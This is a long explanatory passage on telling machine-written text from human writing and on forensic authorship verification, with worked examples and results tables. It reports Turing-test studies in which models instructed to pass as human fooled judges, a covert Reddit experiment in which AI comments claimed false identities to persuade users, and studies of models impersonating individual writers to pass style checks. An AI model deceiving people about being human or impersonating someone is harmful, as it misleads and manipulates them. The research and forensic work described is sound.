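Averaging more messages reduces the random variation in their scores but not the effect of the writer's usual style. Suppose Marta's formal English raises the score of every message she writes by 0.8, as much as a bot's style would. A single message might well score low by chance and escape suspicion. The average of a hundred would be almost exactly the same as a bot's, so the moderator would be more confident and still wrong. Messages she wrote before ChatGPT existed would protect her much better than a larger sample of recent ones.

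Averaging also assumes that one source wrote everything. If a person has a chatbot write one post in ten, the account's average rises by only 0.08, too little to detect among the differences between people. A moderator who suspects this has to group the questionable posts by something other than their scores, such as date or topic, because averaging only the highest-scoring posts would make almost anyone look like a bot.

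Even a very good account-level detector can accuse many people if bots are rare. On a forum with 10,000 accounts, 100 of them bots, a detector that catches 90 of the bots and wrongly flags 1% of the people would flag 99 people, more than the number of bots it caught. Trokhymovych and colleagues say that nobody should use their detectors for automatic bans, and that a person should review any case before a platform punishes an account.

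### When the judge can ask questions

Unlike the reader of a post, someone in a chat can reply and judge the response. Alan Turing based a test on this in 1950, in which a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, both claiming to be human, and has to pick the person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran it with 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants. Judges had five minutes with both partners side by side, and the analysis covered 1,023 games.

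They told every language model to convince the judge that it was human. Some versions of GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 also received a persona, a description of the kind of person to play, which included a casual way of writing. For comparison, the researchers added GPT-4o without a persona and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The table gives the share of games in which the judge took the program for the human:

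| Program | Students | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona doubled the rate at which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human. Judges who met that version picked the real person only 27% of the time, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.27. Random choices would have given 50%, so the judges were evidently responding to something that misled them. ELIZA's low score suggests that they were paying attention.

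The judges' explanations suggest what went wrong. They most often cited linguistic style (27% of games), such as a typo or a more "human" choice of words, which a persona can change. Judges were more accurate when they cited how a partner handled questions, or a partner not knowing something that an AI should know, but they gave these reasons less often. Most judges made small talk, and questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective. Saying something strange and watching the reaction worked better, but few tried it.

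Judges who often used chatbots, or said they knew a lot about language models, were not consistently better than other judges, much like the Czech readers in Milička's experiment. The median game had only eight messages, which gave even an experienced judge little evidence.

Other tests have also found that people do badly at telling bots from humans in short chats. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an earlier game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a model playing a persona. They guessed correctly in 68% of all games but only 60% of those against a bot. The imitation was easier here because players had no real person alongside for comparison.

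*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) later tested the game in Finnish, predicting in advance that judges would beat chance because the language and culture would be harder for a model to imitate. In 36 games, judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. With so few games, the true success rate among decided verdicts could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds. The result is good evidence that a smaller language does not make a chatbot easy to spot, but it cannot show whether judges have a modest advantage.

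Pagan and colleagues suggest that people judge whether a text seems plausible on the surface and miss the differences in emotion and structure that the classifier detected. The reasons Jones and Bergen's judges gave fit this explanation, although the two studies used different models and no one ran the classifier on the chats. So a casual tone in the chat should not reassure Dan much. He would learn more by asking about something that only he and Marta know.

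### The experiment on ChangeMyView

Readers of an ordinary forum, unlike judges in a laboratory test, usually have no warning that a writer may be a machine. *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) describes an experiment that University of Zurich researchers ran on such readers without their knowledge. From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers posted AI-written replies from dozens of accounts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. People on the team reviewed the replies before posting them. The forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI-generated content.

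The researchers wanted to measure how persuasive language models are, according to their summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that 1,783 comments earned 137 "deltas", the mark a poster awards to someone who has changed their mind, or about one for every thirteen comments. Some accounts claimed personal histories, and 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* lists a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

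No reader exposed the experiment during its four months of comments, though some may have had private suspicions. The researchers disclosed it to the moderators afterwards, as planned, and the moderators told the forum in April 2025. The comments may have been hard to spot because the forum's members expect orderly, well-argued replies, which is how chatbots write by default. The human review would also have caught obvious slips.

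The moderators said they would have refused permission if the researchers had asked. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical", and the company announced formal legal demands against the researchers. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning. The researchers then abandoned the study.

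## Comparing a text with one person's known writing

The members of ChangeMyView didn't know the commenters, so they had nothing to compare the comments with. But Dan has four years of Marta's messages, and her teacher could find essays she wrote in class. An analyst can use texts like these to test whether a named person wrote the questioned text. Linguists call this authorship verification.

Deciding whether one particular person wrote a text is harder than choosing between Hamilton and Madison, where the analyst only has to say whose writing is more similar. With a single candidate, someone has to decide how similar is similar enough, and no principle sets that threshold, as the British forensic linguist Tim Grant explains in *The Idea of Progress in Forensic Authorship Analysis*. The analyst must also assume that the known texts are typical of the person. One old essay is weak support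 for that assumption, and several on different subjects are better.

### Whether every idiolect is unique

Coulthard (2004) held that every native speaker has a distinct version of the language, which shows in that speaker's combinations of choices. Taken literally, this excludes Marta, who learned English as an adult, but the reasoning about combinations applies to her too. *IDIOLEX* (Kantharuban, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) quotes Bloch's original 1948 definition of an idiolect, which covered only one speaker talking to one other person at one time. Under that definition, Marta could have one idiolect with Dan and another with her sister.

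Grant argues that an analyst often doesn't need Coulthard's claim. If only Marta or her neighbour could have typed the message about the boiler, it is enough that the two write differently, which Grant calls pairwise distinctiveness. An analyst who relies on population-level distinctiveness, meaning that a person's habits differ from everyone else's, needs large-scale tests to support it.

The weaker claim is harder to use when a machine is suspected, because nobody can list every alternative to "Marta wrote it". The message could have come from any of dozens of models, with any prompt, and a person could have edited it afterwards. Dan can still compare the message with what one particular chatbot would write, but a result in Marta's favour rules out only that chatbot.

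In a 2023 book, the linguist Andrea Nini proposed an explanation for why idiolects should be unique, and *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (Nini, Halvani and colleagues, 2024) builds on it. The brain stores words that often occur together as a single unit, which saves effort. That is why English speakers say "big mistake" and not "large mistake", though no grammatical rule forbids the second. The more often someone uses a sequence, the more automatic it becomes, as walking or typing does. Almost every English speaker has "of the" as a unit. But one academic may automatically write "it is known that" and another "it is well established that", because they have read and written different things. Nini concludes that no two people have exactly the same grammar at any given time.

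Some evidence suggests that people's writing is quite individual. Grant describes a 2019 experiment by Krzysztof Kredens and colleagues, who used a single forum post to search for its author among 114,000 writers. Other posts by the same person appeared in the top thirty results 48% of the time, and 90% of the time when the search started from fifty posts, whereas guessing would hardly ever succeed. But with 588,000 writers, the figures fell to 19% and 45%. The search may also have matched people's favourite subjects as well as their style.

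Some people are easier to recognise from their writing than others. Grant takes Wright's work on emails from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, as some support for this. Wright's *Stylistics versus Statistics* studied more than 60,000 emails by 176 Enron employees.

The rest of the theory is assumption, since no collection of texts can show that a person's habits are unique among all speakers of a language. Nini and colleagues also accept that they cannot know for certain how a writer's brain stores a given sequence. Their theory is a plausible reason to look at grammar, but an analyst's confidence should depend on how often the method makes mistakes on similar texts.

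### Two murders and the messages sent afterwards

The best-known cases in this field concern people who wrote as their victims. After David Hodgson killed Jenny Nicholl in 2005, he texted her family from her phone. Grant's *How text-messaging slips can help catch murderers* reports that pairs of messages by Nicholl differed significantly less than pairs with one message from each writer, and that the disputed messages were closer in style to Hodgson's. Coulthard gave evidence about the messages, and the appeal judges upheld his approach and opinions in 2009.

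This comparison was between two people, so pairwise distinctiveness was enough. It also depended on the police being right that nobody else could have sent the messages. A language model, which either person could have used, would now be a third candidate.

Jamie Starbuck kept up a similar deception for much longer. According to YNaija, a news site, Starbuck met Debbie online in July 2009, married her on 21 April 2010 and probably killed her eight days later, at their home in Nottingham. He then travelled through 32 countries for 31 months, emailing her family and friends in her name. Police arrested him at Heathrow Airport in January 2013. He admitted the murder, and in May 2013 a judge set a minimum term of 30 years (Pontz, 2013, *Judge Tells Wife Killer*). Zeng and Nini place the murder on a cruise in 2012, which does not fit the reports from the court.

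Debbie used many semicolons and Jamie used few. The disputed emails contained even more than Debbie's own, according to CREST, a British centre for research on security threats. But the two also used semicolons for different grammatical purposes, and the emails followed Jamie's pattern, although a count alone would have made Debbie seem the more likely author. Jamie had copied how often she used the mark, and overdone it, without noticing what she used it for.

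Two writers can use semicolons equally often but in different ways. In an invented example, one writer puts them between complete sentences, as in "The train was late; we missed dinner." The other puts them where most people would use a comma, as in "We missed dinner; but not the film."

In a case like this the analysts know what the police suspect, and they can easily find what they expect to find. To limit this risk, Grant and Grieve (2022) explain in *The Starbuck Case*, they split the work. Grieve did the analysis and saw only the texts that Grant passed on, while Grant wrote the report for the court. They chose the features from the texts themselves, not from a standard list. They think such precautions reduce the risk of bias but may never remove it.

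Grant has since turned the division of labour into a general procedure. The analyst first receives only the known texts and lists the features that separate the writers. The analyst may not change this list afterwards. If there is enough material, the analyst tests the list on known texts that the case manager held back. The analyst sees the questioned text last. Marta's teacher could do much the same with a colleague's help, which would stop the teacher from picking out whatever looks suspicious in the essay.

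### Hiding the topic

Software can compare far more features than a person can, but some of those features may reflect the subject of a text instead of its writer. Nini and colleagues give the example of the four characters "f th", which reflect grammar in "of the" and "if that" but the subject in "grief therapy". If Marta's known messages are mostly about the boiler, any message about a boiler may look like hers.

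Topic masking removes that clue. One technique, TextDistortion, replaces every word outside a list of very common ones with an asterisk. POSNoise, which Oren Halvani and Lukas Graner introduced in 2021, replaces content words with their parts of speech and keeps function words and punctuation. A sentence such as "The boiler has stopped, and it is cold in the kitchen" becomes

The NOUN has VERB, and it is ADJECTIVE in the NOUN

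Mosteller and Wallace left out "war" for the same reason. Masking also removes useful evidence, because a person's favourite nouns and adjectives are habits too. Halvani and Graner found that masking clearly helped when the known and questioned texts differed in subject or kind, but often made results worse when they didn't. They still recommend it for forensic work, since a match based on shared subject matter could send the wrong person to prison.

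### Shared sequences and the impostors method

After masking, the simplest comparison is to see how many short sequences two texts have in common. An n-gram is a sequence of n items. Johnson and Wright describe chunks of two to six words, while many programs use characters. N-gram tracing, in the version that Zeng and Nini used, lists every sequence of nine characters in each text and calculates

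overlap = sequences found in both texts / sequences in the shorter list

The words in this example are unmasked to make it easier to follow. With spaces counted as characters, "let me know if" contains six nine-character sequences and "let me know when" contains eight. They share the first four, from "let me kn" to " me know ", so the overlap is 4/6, or 0.67.

The analyst can print the shared sequences and show them to a jury. Sequences of nine characters usually contain something recognisable, but shorter ones may not. Grant notes that "es" occurs three times in the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, and that it is difficult to say what this reveals about Dickens's language. The length of the texts is a greater problem. Standard methods work poorly on texts of fewer than 500 words, and the criminal texts that the German federal police examined between 2002 and 2005 averaged 248 words.

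Overlap alone also gives as much credit for a sequence that everyone uses as for one that hardly anyone does. The impostors method deals with this by bringing in other writers. To test the essay, the teacher would need Marta's known essays and a set of essays by other people, the impostors. The program then works in rounds:

1. It picks a random part of the features, such as some of the most frequent sequences of four characters.
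2. It measures how close the questioned essay is to Marta's known essays and to those of the impostors, using only those features.
3. It records whether Marta's essays came closest, or in a newer version, where they ranked.

If Marta's essays are the closest match in nearly every round, the resemblance does not depend on a few features that happen to match. Zeng and Nini used 25 rounds, with 300 features and 100 impostors in the pool. Nini and colleagues report that Moshe Koppel and Yaron Winter, who invented the method, got it to work on pairs of texts as short as 500 words.

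The method's accuracy depends on the choice of impostors. In a 2021 test on chat logs, Halvani got 92% of verdicts right with other chat logs as impostors, 74% with blogs, and 54%, which is close to guessing, with business emails or academic articles. The writers' backgrounds must matter too. If all the impostors are native speakers, an essay by another adult learner of English could come out closest to Marta's only because both writers are learners.

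The method is also difficult to explain in court, because its result depends on thousands of sequences and on random choices that make the score vary slightly from run to run. *idiolect* (Nini, 2026) presents free software that lists the most influential features and shows them in context. Because the code is public, an expert for the other side can repeat the analysis.

### Grammar models and LambdaG

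Nini and colleagues' method, LambdaG, follows more directly from the theory of stored sequences. It compares how predictable a text is given Marta's grammar with how predictable it is given someone else's.

First, the software masks all the texts with POSNoise and cuts them into sentences. It then builds a grammar model from Marta's known texts. This is a small language model that contains only function words, punctuation and labels such as NOUN. It estimates the probability of each item from up to nine items before it in the same sentence. It also reserves a little probability for sequences that don't appear in Marta's known texts, so that one new phrase can't rule her out.

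The software then builds 100 reference models from other people's texts. Each uses a random sample with as many sentences as Marta's, so that neither side has the advantage of more data. For every item t in the questioned text, it compares the probabilities:

λ_G = sum over all items t of the average, over the reference models, of log [ P(t | items before it, Marta's model) / P(t | items before it, reference model) ]

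A positive total favours Marta, and a negative total favours someone else. The phrase "it would be greatly appreciated if" shows how a total builds up. After masking, it is "it would be ADVERB VERB if". Suppose the probabilities are as follows, with a single reference model to keep the arithmetic short:

| Item | Items before it | Marta's model | Reference model | Ratio | Log (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
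| be | it would | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.18 |
| ADVERB | it would be | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4 | 0.60 |
| VERB | it would be ADVERB | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.30 |
| if | it would be ADVERB VERB | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 | 0.78 |

The logs add up to 1.86, which is equivalent to multiplying the ratios to get 72, so the phrase is 72 times as probable under Marta's grammar as under the other one. A phrase like "of the" would contribute almost nothing, since everyone uses it. If the message had contained "just wondering if" and Marta never wrote that, its ratio would be below 1 and its log would lower the total.

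Nini and colleagues found that the raw totals are on the wrong scale. An analyst must therefore calibrate them on cases with known answers before Dan can apply the 72 to his odds as a likelihood ratio.

This comparison protects Marta from the weakness of ordinary detectors, which flagged the TOEFL essays because their wording was easy to predict. LambdaG also measures predictability, but it compares two predictions of the same text, so simple grammar that is easy to predict for everyone cancels out. Only patterns that are more predictable from Marta's own habits count as evidence that she wrote the text.

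LambdaG is also the easiest of the computational methods to explain. Its score is a sum over single words, so the software can colour each word by its contribution, and an expert can point to the phrases that contributed most. Many of these phrases look unremarkable, such as "enough to be" followed by an adverb and a verb, and Nini and colleagues think it plausible that the writers do not know they use them. The semicolons in the Starbuck emails were a habit of this kind, though the analysts found it by reading.

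### Neural style embeddings

A style embedding represents how a text's author writes as a list of numbers, much as the software in Pagan and colleagues' study represented what a reply meant. LUAR (Learning Universal Authorship Representations) is a neural network that learns to produce these lists from a very large collection of texts by known authors. Training makes lists from the same author more similar and lists from different authors less similar. An analyst can then compare Marta's known texts with the questioned one by measuring how similar their lists are.

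Kantharuban and colleagues trained a similar system on Reddit comments in Spanish and Arabic to place sentences from the same comment closest together, then sentences by the same author, then sentences from the same regional community. Versions of it correctly identified the author of a single Spanish sentence only 31% to 38% of the time. Like every other method, embeddings need more text than one sentence.

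Their greatest drawback in court is that nobody can say which habits the numbers represent. An expert can report that two lists are similar and how often the system has been right before, but not what Marta does that other people don't. Grant describes a 2013 English case about a disputed will in which the judge dismissed a heavily computational analysis, apparently partly because the expert could not explain its result.

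A method can also be easy to explain but wrong. In 1991 a technique called CUSUM helped persuade the Court of Appeal in London that someone else's words had got into a suspect's confession. It plotted two lines, typically for sentence length and for the number of two- and three-letter words, and an easily visible gap between them supposedly revealed a second author. By 1994 five published studies had found serious problems with the technique. Grant therefore wants both a tested method and an explanation, and suggests running a computational analysis alongside a linguist's reading and offering evidence only when the two agree.

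### How often the methods are right about people

Nini and colleagues compared LambdaG with seven other methods on twelve collections of English texts. In each test, a method received some known writing by one person and one questioned text. The same person had written both in exactly half of the tests, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows the average lengths in tokens and the share of correct verdicts. The impostors method and LambdaG worked on masked texts, while LUAR worked on the original wording after further training on similar texts.

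| Kind of text | Known / questioned length | Impostors | LambdaG | LUAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | 592 / 754 | 92% | 96% | 95% |
| Amazon reviews | 860 / 868 | 86% | 92% | 88% |
| Forum posts | 799 / 817 | 89% | 91% | 88% |
| Work emails | 763 / 882 | 82% | 91% | 72% |
| Blog posts | 740 / 882 | 83% | 89% | 90% |
| Wikipedia discussions | 492 / 626 | 85% | 88% | 89% |
| Question-and-answer posts | 2,306 / 2,114 | 69% | 87% | 61% |
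| Film reviews | 690 / 366 | 78% | 80% | 83% |
| Scientific papers | 1,479 / 2,492 | 78% | 78% | 70% |
| Hotel and restaurant reviews | 139 / 167 | 65% | 77% | 75% |
| Travel reviews | 698 / 252 | 69% | 76% | 71% |
| News articles | 680 / 942 | 68% | 71% | 81% |

Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. The email collection, for example, had only 96 tests, so LambdaG's 91% could easily be six points too high or too low.

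Register mattered more than length. LambdaG did best on chat logs, although the scientific papers were more than twice as long. People have a lot of freedom in how they chat, while editors and conventions make academic and news prose more uniform. In news and academic prose there was also the least evidence for the register tests, so both methods tend to be weak for these kinds of writing. Comparison with known texts works best on casual writing, provided there is enough of it.

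LUAR's accuracy depends on the subject of the texts. It was right only 61% of the time on question-and-answer posts, where each person's known and questioned texts were on different topics. On news it beat LambdaG by ten points, but its accuracy dropped from 81% to 58% when the articles were masked. LUAR was probably recognising the subjects that journalists tend to cover repeatedly, although some of the drop may have occurred because masked text was rare in its original training.

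The choice of reference texts mattered less for LambdaG than for the impostors method. When Nini and colleagues used academic papers as the reference texts for the chat logs, a clearly unsuitable choice, accuracy fell to about 70%, still well above guessing. However, they tested only English and expect other languages to need different preparation.

The mistake that would hurt Marta is a verdict that she did not write her own essay, and overall accuracy does not show how often that happens. LambdaG made this mistake in 7 of 156 tests on chat logs (4%), 35 of 140 on scientific papers (25%), and 35% of those on news articles. On scientific papers it correctly rejected 81% of the texts by other people, so a rejection has a likelihood ratio of 81/25, or about 3. On chat logs the ratio is about 21.

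None of the twelve collections contains student essays, so the teacher can't tell which figure is closer for Marta's essay. Suppose the odds that someone or something else wrote it start at 1 to 9. If the test performs on essays as it does on scientific papers, a rejection would raise those odds to only about 1 to 3. The tests also involved only human writers, so their error rates don't cover a model imitating Marta's earlier essays.

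## Testing the comparison against prompted imitation

The error rates for LambdaG and the other methods were measured on people writing as themselves. If Marta used a chatbot for her essay, she may have pasted in her earlier essays and asked for a new one that sounded like them. Her teacher would then be comparing an imitation with the texts it imitates. Four studies measured how often a verification method accepts such imitations as the person's own writing, and the rates range from 0% to 97%.

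### GPT-4o against six methods

In Zeng and Nini's experiment, GPT-4o received samples of each target's writing and rewrote a stranger's email, text messages or tweets in the target's style. The emails came from Enron employees. Of the six verification methods, n-gram tracing, the impostors method and LambdaG used texts with the topic words masked, while the neural networks LUAR, STAR and AdHominem used the original wording.

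Zeng and Nini converted all the scores into log-likelihood ratios, which are positive if the evidence favours the target as the author and negative if it favours someone else. The great majority were negative for all three kinds of text. STAR gave the most strongly negative values for the imitations, while AdHominem's values stayed close to zero and so gave little evidence either way. The instructions to GPT-4o ranged from one sentence to detailed guidance, but more detail did not consistently improve the imitations.

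The methods gave their least certain results on emails and rejected the tweets most strongly. This fits the register studies, in which models matched people more closely in edited prose than in conversation. A work email gives its writer less freedom than a tweet, so an imitator has fewer personal habits to reproduce.

Some methods rejected GPT-4o's imitations more often than genuine texts by other people. LUAR and STAR did so in all three collections. On emails, LUAR's rejection rate was 69% higher for imitations than for other people's emails, and n-gram tracing's was 40% higher. These gains are less impressive than they sound because both methods often mistook one Enron employee for another. No rate can exceed 100%, so LUAR rejected at most 59% of other people's emails (100 / 1.69), and n-gram tracing at most 71%. LambdaG and the impostors method accepted slightly more imitations than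 human texts.

GPT-4o always rewrote the same passage within each collection, so the results for emails depend on one writer's text, and an unusual passage could have shifted them all. The study also had no human readers, and Dan might well believe a message that all six methods would reject.

### People repeat themselves more than models do

It seems odd that a text written to resemble Marta's looks less like hers than a stranger's does. Zeng and Nini looked for the reason in how varied the texts were, using three measures. The sentence "The boiler has stopped and the landlord has not called" shows how two of them work.

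The type-token ratio is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. The sentence has ten words, of which eight are different, so the ratio is 0.8. Entropy measures how hard it is to predict a word drawn at random from the text. If p₁ to pₙ are the shares of the n different words,

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

"The" and "has" each make up a fifth of the sentence and the other six words a tenth each, which gives 2.92 bits. Ten different words would give 3.32 bits. The third measure is the compressed file's size. A compression program saves space wherever a stretch of text repeats an earlier one.

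The imitations were more varied than the target's own writing on all three measures, in every collection. People repeat the same phrases, as Marta does with "greatly appreciated", and GPT-4o did so less. This directly affects n-gram tracing, because a text that seldom repeats habitual phrases shares fewer sequences with the known texts.

Nobody can trace the decisions of LUAR and STAR in this way. Zeng and Nini suggest that the two networks may be detecting machine text by accident while they compare authors. If so, LUAR might reject the essay because it is unlike Marta's writing, because it is like a machine's, or both, and the teacher could not tell which. Zeng and Nini offer the difference in variety as only part of the explanation, and they tested a single model.

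### Six newer models and a hundred reviewers

*How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested six models from December 2025 and January 2026 on Amazon product reviews of about 700 words. The researchers started with 2,144 people who had each written at least six reviews, all about different kinds of products, and kept the 100 whose reviews were most alike in style. Each model read three reviews by one person and wrote a new one about a kind of product that the three did not cover. The models did this with two sets of samples and two versions of the instructions for each person, producing 2,400 reviews in total.

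Gupta and Ishihara judged the results with LUAR and defined the distance between two reviews as

distance = 1 − cosine similarity

where the cosine similarity is the one Pagan and colleagues used to compare meanings. Before testing any model, they measured distances between genuine reviews from the whole pool. Two reviews by the same person were 0.197 apart on average, and two by different people were 0.371 apart. The threshold that best separated the two groups was 0.265, so a new review counted as a successful imitation if it was closer than that to the person's own.

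Gemini 3 Pro's reviews were on average 0.300 away from their targets, which is between the two human figures. Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.377, was about as far from its target as a random other reviewer. Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek 3.2 and the standard and Pro versions of GPT-5.2 all averaged more than 0.43, further than a random reviewer who wasn't imitating anyone. Zeng and Nini's odd result therefore also appears with newer models and a different kind of text.

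LUAR accepted 32.5% of Gemini's reviews, 2.5% of Claude's, 1.5% of Grok's and none from the other three models. Some genuine reviews by strangers also fall under the threshold. In the published figures, the two human averages are about 2.5 standard deviations apart. If the distances follow bell curves of equal width, roughly 7% of pairs by different people would pass as the work of one person. By that rough estimate, only Gemini's reviews passed more often than strangers' reviews would.

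### Copying that looks like imitation

Gemini's lead came largely from copying. Gupta and Ishihara checked for this by comparing each new review with the samples the model had read, sentence by sentence. They counted the sentences that matched exactly, and for the rest they counted shared runs of three words:

overlap = three-word runs in both sentences / three-word runs in either sentence

One reviewer wrote "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and Gemini produced "Convincing the developers to implement it is the hard part". The original contains seven three-word sequences and Gemini's version contains eight. The two sentences share five, from "to implement it" to "the hard part", out of ten different sequences, so the overlap is 0.5.

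People repeat their own sentences too, so the check needs a human baseline. Gupta and Ishihara compared three of each person's six genuine reviews with the other three. The last column of the table shows the average, across all 100 reviewers, of each reviewer's closest sentence match. Ranges cover the two versions of the instructions.

| Source of the review | Accepted as the reviewer's | Sentences repeated exactly | Overlap of the closest match |
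|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% | 690–743 | 0.90–0.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% | 11–17 | 0.23–0.27 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% | 2–38 | 0.09–0.22 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 34–47 | 0.28–0.29 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 2–3 | 0.15–0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0% | 1–13 | 0.10–0.29 |
| The same person | | 58 | 0.33 |

Gemini repeated about twelve times as many sentences as the reviewers did. The true gap is wider, because the human comparison set three reviews against three, which gave it more text in which to find matches. Gemini copied nearly as much when the instructions explicitly forbade copying as when they didn't. It also did better when its new review shared more vocabulary with the samples, as expected if it was reusing their wording. The two GPT models and Claude Opus repeated less than people do, which agrees with Zeng and Nini's measurements of variety.

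A copied sentence contains the writer's real habits, so LUAR's high similarity score was justified, but it isn't evidence that the person wrote the new review. In the Unabomber case, shared phrases pointed to one man because nobody else was copying his writing. If a model may have had access to Marta's old essays, a striking phrase that reappears in the new text could come from her or from the model, and a high similarity score alone doesn't distinguish the two. Models trained on a writer's work can also memorise passages, as Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) point out in *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation*, so the check is worth running whatever kind of imitation the analyst suspects.

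The check is harder to use outside the laboratory. Gupta and Ishihara knew exactly which reviews each model had read. Marta's teacher may not have the essays that went into the chatbot, and without them would find no copying even if there was plenty. Finding some would not prove that the chatbot wrote the essay, since students reuse their own sentences. The teacher would have to compare the amount of copying with how much Marta's supervised essays repeat one another.

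### Consistent writers are easier to imitate

Most of the models tended to imitate reviewers more closely when those reviewers wrote consistently. Gupta and Ishihara ranked the 100 people by how similar each person's reviews were to one another and by how close the imitations came, then correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean that the rankings were identical, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated. The correlation was 0.66 for Gemini, about 0.5 for Claude Opus and between 0.37 and 0.45 for the GPT models and Grok. DeepSeek's was 0.23, which could be due to chance.

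Reviewers with unusual but steady writing habits were not reliably easier or harder to imitate than reviewers who wrote like many others.

Part of this result may come from how it was measured. The study used LUAR to measure both consistency and success, and any new text lies further, on average, from a scattered set of reviews than from a tight cluster with the same centre. The finding is still plausible, because three samples by an erratic writer give a model a less consistent style to follow than three by a steady writer.

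Consistency also makes a person recognisable. Marta has written in the same way for four years, so a verification method can learn her habits from a few messages, and so can a chatbot. A match is strong evidence against her neighbour having written a message in the neighbour's own style, but weaker evidence against someone having fed her messages to a model to imitate her. Success rates on ordinary reviewers would probably be lower than those in the table, because Gupta and Ishihara picked the 100 most consistent reviewers.

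### A model's own habits show through

If a model keeps its own habits when asked to imitate someone, its imitations should be recognisable as its own. Gupta and Ishihara tested this by training a classifier to sort the reviews into seven classes, one for each of the six models and one for the human reviewers. It was right 87% of the time, although each model had imitated 100 different people. It recognised more than 95% of the human reviews. Gemini was the hardest to identify, at under 74%, and the classifier most often mistook its reviews for human ones, probably because so many of their sentences were written by humans.

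Simple counts of words and word pairs worked as well as LUAR's lists of numbers. The most useful clues included contractions such as "I've" and "don't" and very common words such as "the" and "it". The sources differed more in how often they used these words than in whether they used them. An earlier study, *Unveiling Identity Deception in Cybercrime* (Thompson and Ishihara, 2025), similarly found that ChatGPT often fell back on a limited set of its own habitual words when imitating 50 Amazon reviewers. Version 4 was only modestly better than version 3.5. Mikros had found much the same when GPT-4o imitated literary authors.

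This lets the teacher also compare an essay that resembles Marta's earlier ones with imitations of Marta by the chatbots she could have used, which may reveal the model's habits. But the 87% comes from a classifier that was trained on other reviews by the same six models, and an unfamiliar version could lower it sharply, as happened with Nakajima and Mizuno's detectors.

### Why two other studies report more success

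*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) reports that imitations usually passed as the imitated person's writing, at least in some kinds of writing. Six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, imitated 400 ordinary writers of news articles, Enron emails, Reddit posts and blogs. Each model received five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another real text by the same person, and wrote its own version of that text. Classifiers trained for the study then judged whether the same person had written both versions. For comparison, four of the models also wrote from the summary alone.

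| Kind of text | Accepted, with five samples | Accepted, with no samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 95–97% | 93–94% |
| Emails | 96–97% | 85–86% |
| Reddit posts | 50–66% | 49–57% |
| Blog posts | 17–21% | 8–10% |

The last column shows that the classifiers accepted 93% or more of the news articles written by models that had never seen the person's writing and so couldn't imitate it. Both texts in each pair told the same story, and the classifiers evidently mistook shared content for shared authorship. Imitation can explain only the gain from providing samples. For the four models with both results, that gain was 2 to 4 percentage points on news, 10 or 11 on emails, 6 to 13 on Reddit posts and 7 to 11 on blogs. Increasing the number of samples from two to ten made very little difference.

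The samples had a larger effect on GPTZero, a general AI detector, which classified over 99% of the genuine texts as human. It classified only 2% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's emails as human without samples, but 54% with them. For GPT-4o's emails the figure rose from 0.1% to 17%, and on the other three kinds of text it stayed below 1% even with samples. Wang and colleagues suspect that GPTZero detects OpenAI's models better than others, so the difference between the models may reflect the detector more than the quality of their imitation. Still, giving a model the supposed writer's earlier emails can greatly change a detector's verdict on the email it writes.

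Alperin, Leekha and colleagues (2025), in *Masks and Mimicry*, had small open models rewrite fan fiction to pass as the work of one of five prolific authors. They counted only pairs of stories that a neural network called BigBird had correctly attributed to different people, and measured how often a rewrite led it to attribute the pair to the same person. On average, the two models they compared succeeded 50% and 55% of the time, and results for individual authors ranged from about 11% to 79%. The study's headline figure of 78% is for a single author under the most favourable conditions.

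| Study | Imitators | Texts | Judge | Imitations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and Nini | GPT-4o | Emails, text messages, tweets | Six methods, three of them on masked texts | Few |
| Gupta and Ishihara | Six models from the winter of 2025–26 | Product reviews | LUAR | 0–32.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | Six models from 2024 and 2025 | News, emails, Reddit posts, blogs | Classifiers trained for the study | 17–97% |
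| Alperin and colleagues | Small open models | Fan fiction | BigBird | About 11–79% |

Better models can't explain the higher rates. Alperin and colleagues used some of the weakest models of the four studies and fooled their judge about half the time, while GPT-5.2 never fooled LUAR. The clearest comparison is between Zeng and Nini's study and Wang and colleagues', because both had GPT-4o imitate Enron employees. In Zeng and Nini's study, the six methods mostly rejected the emails or gave inconclusive results. In Wang and colleagues' study, the classifiers accepted 96% of the emails.

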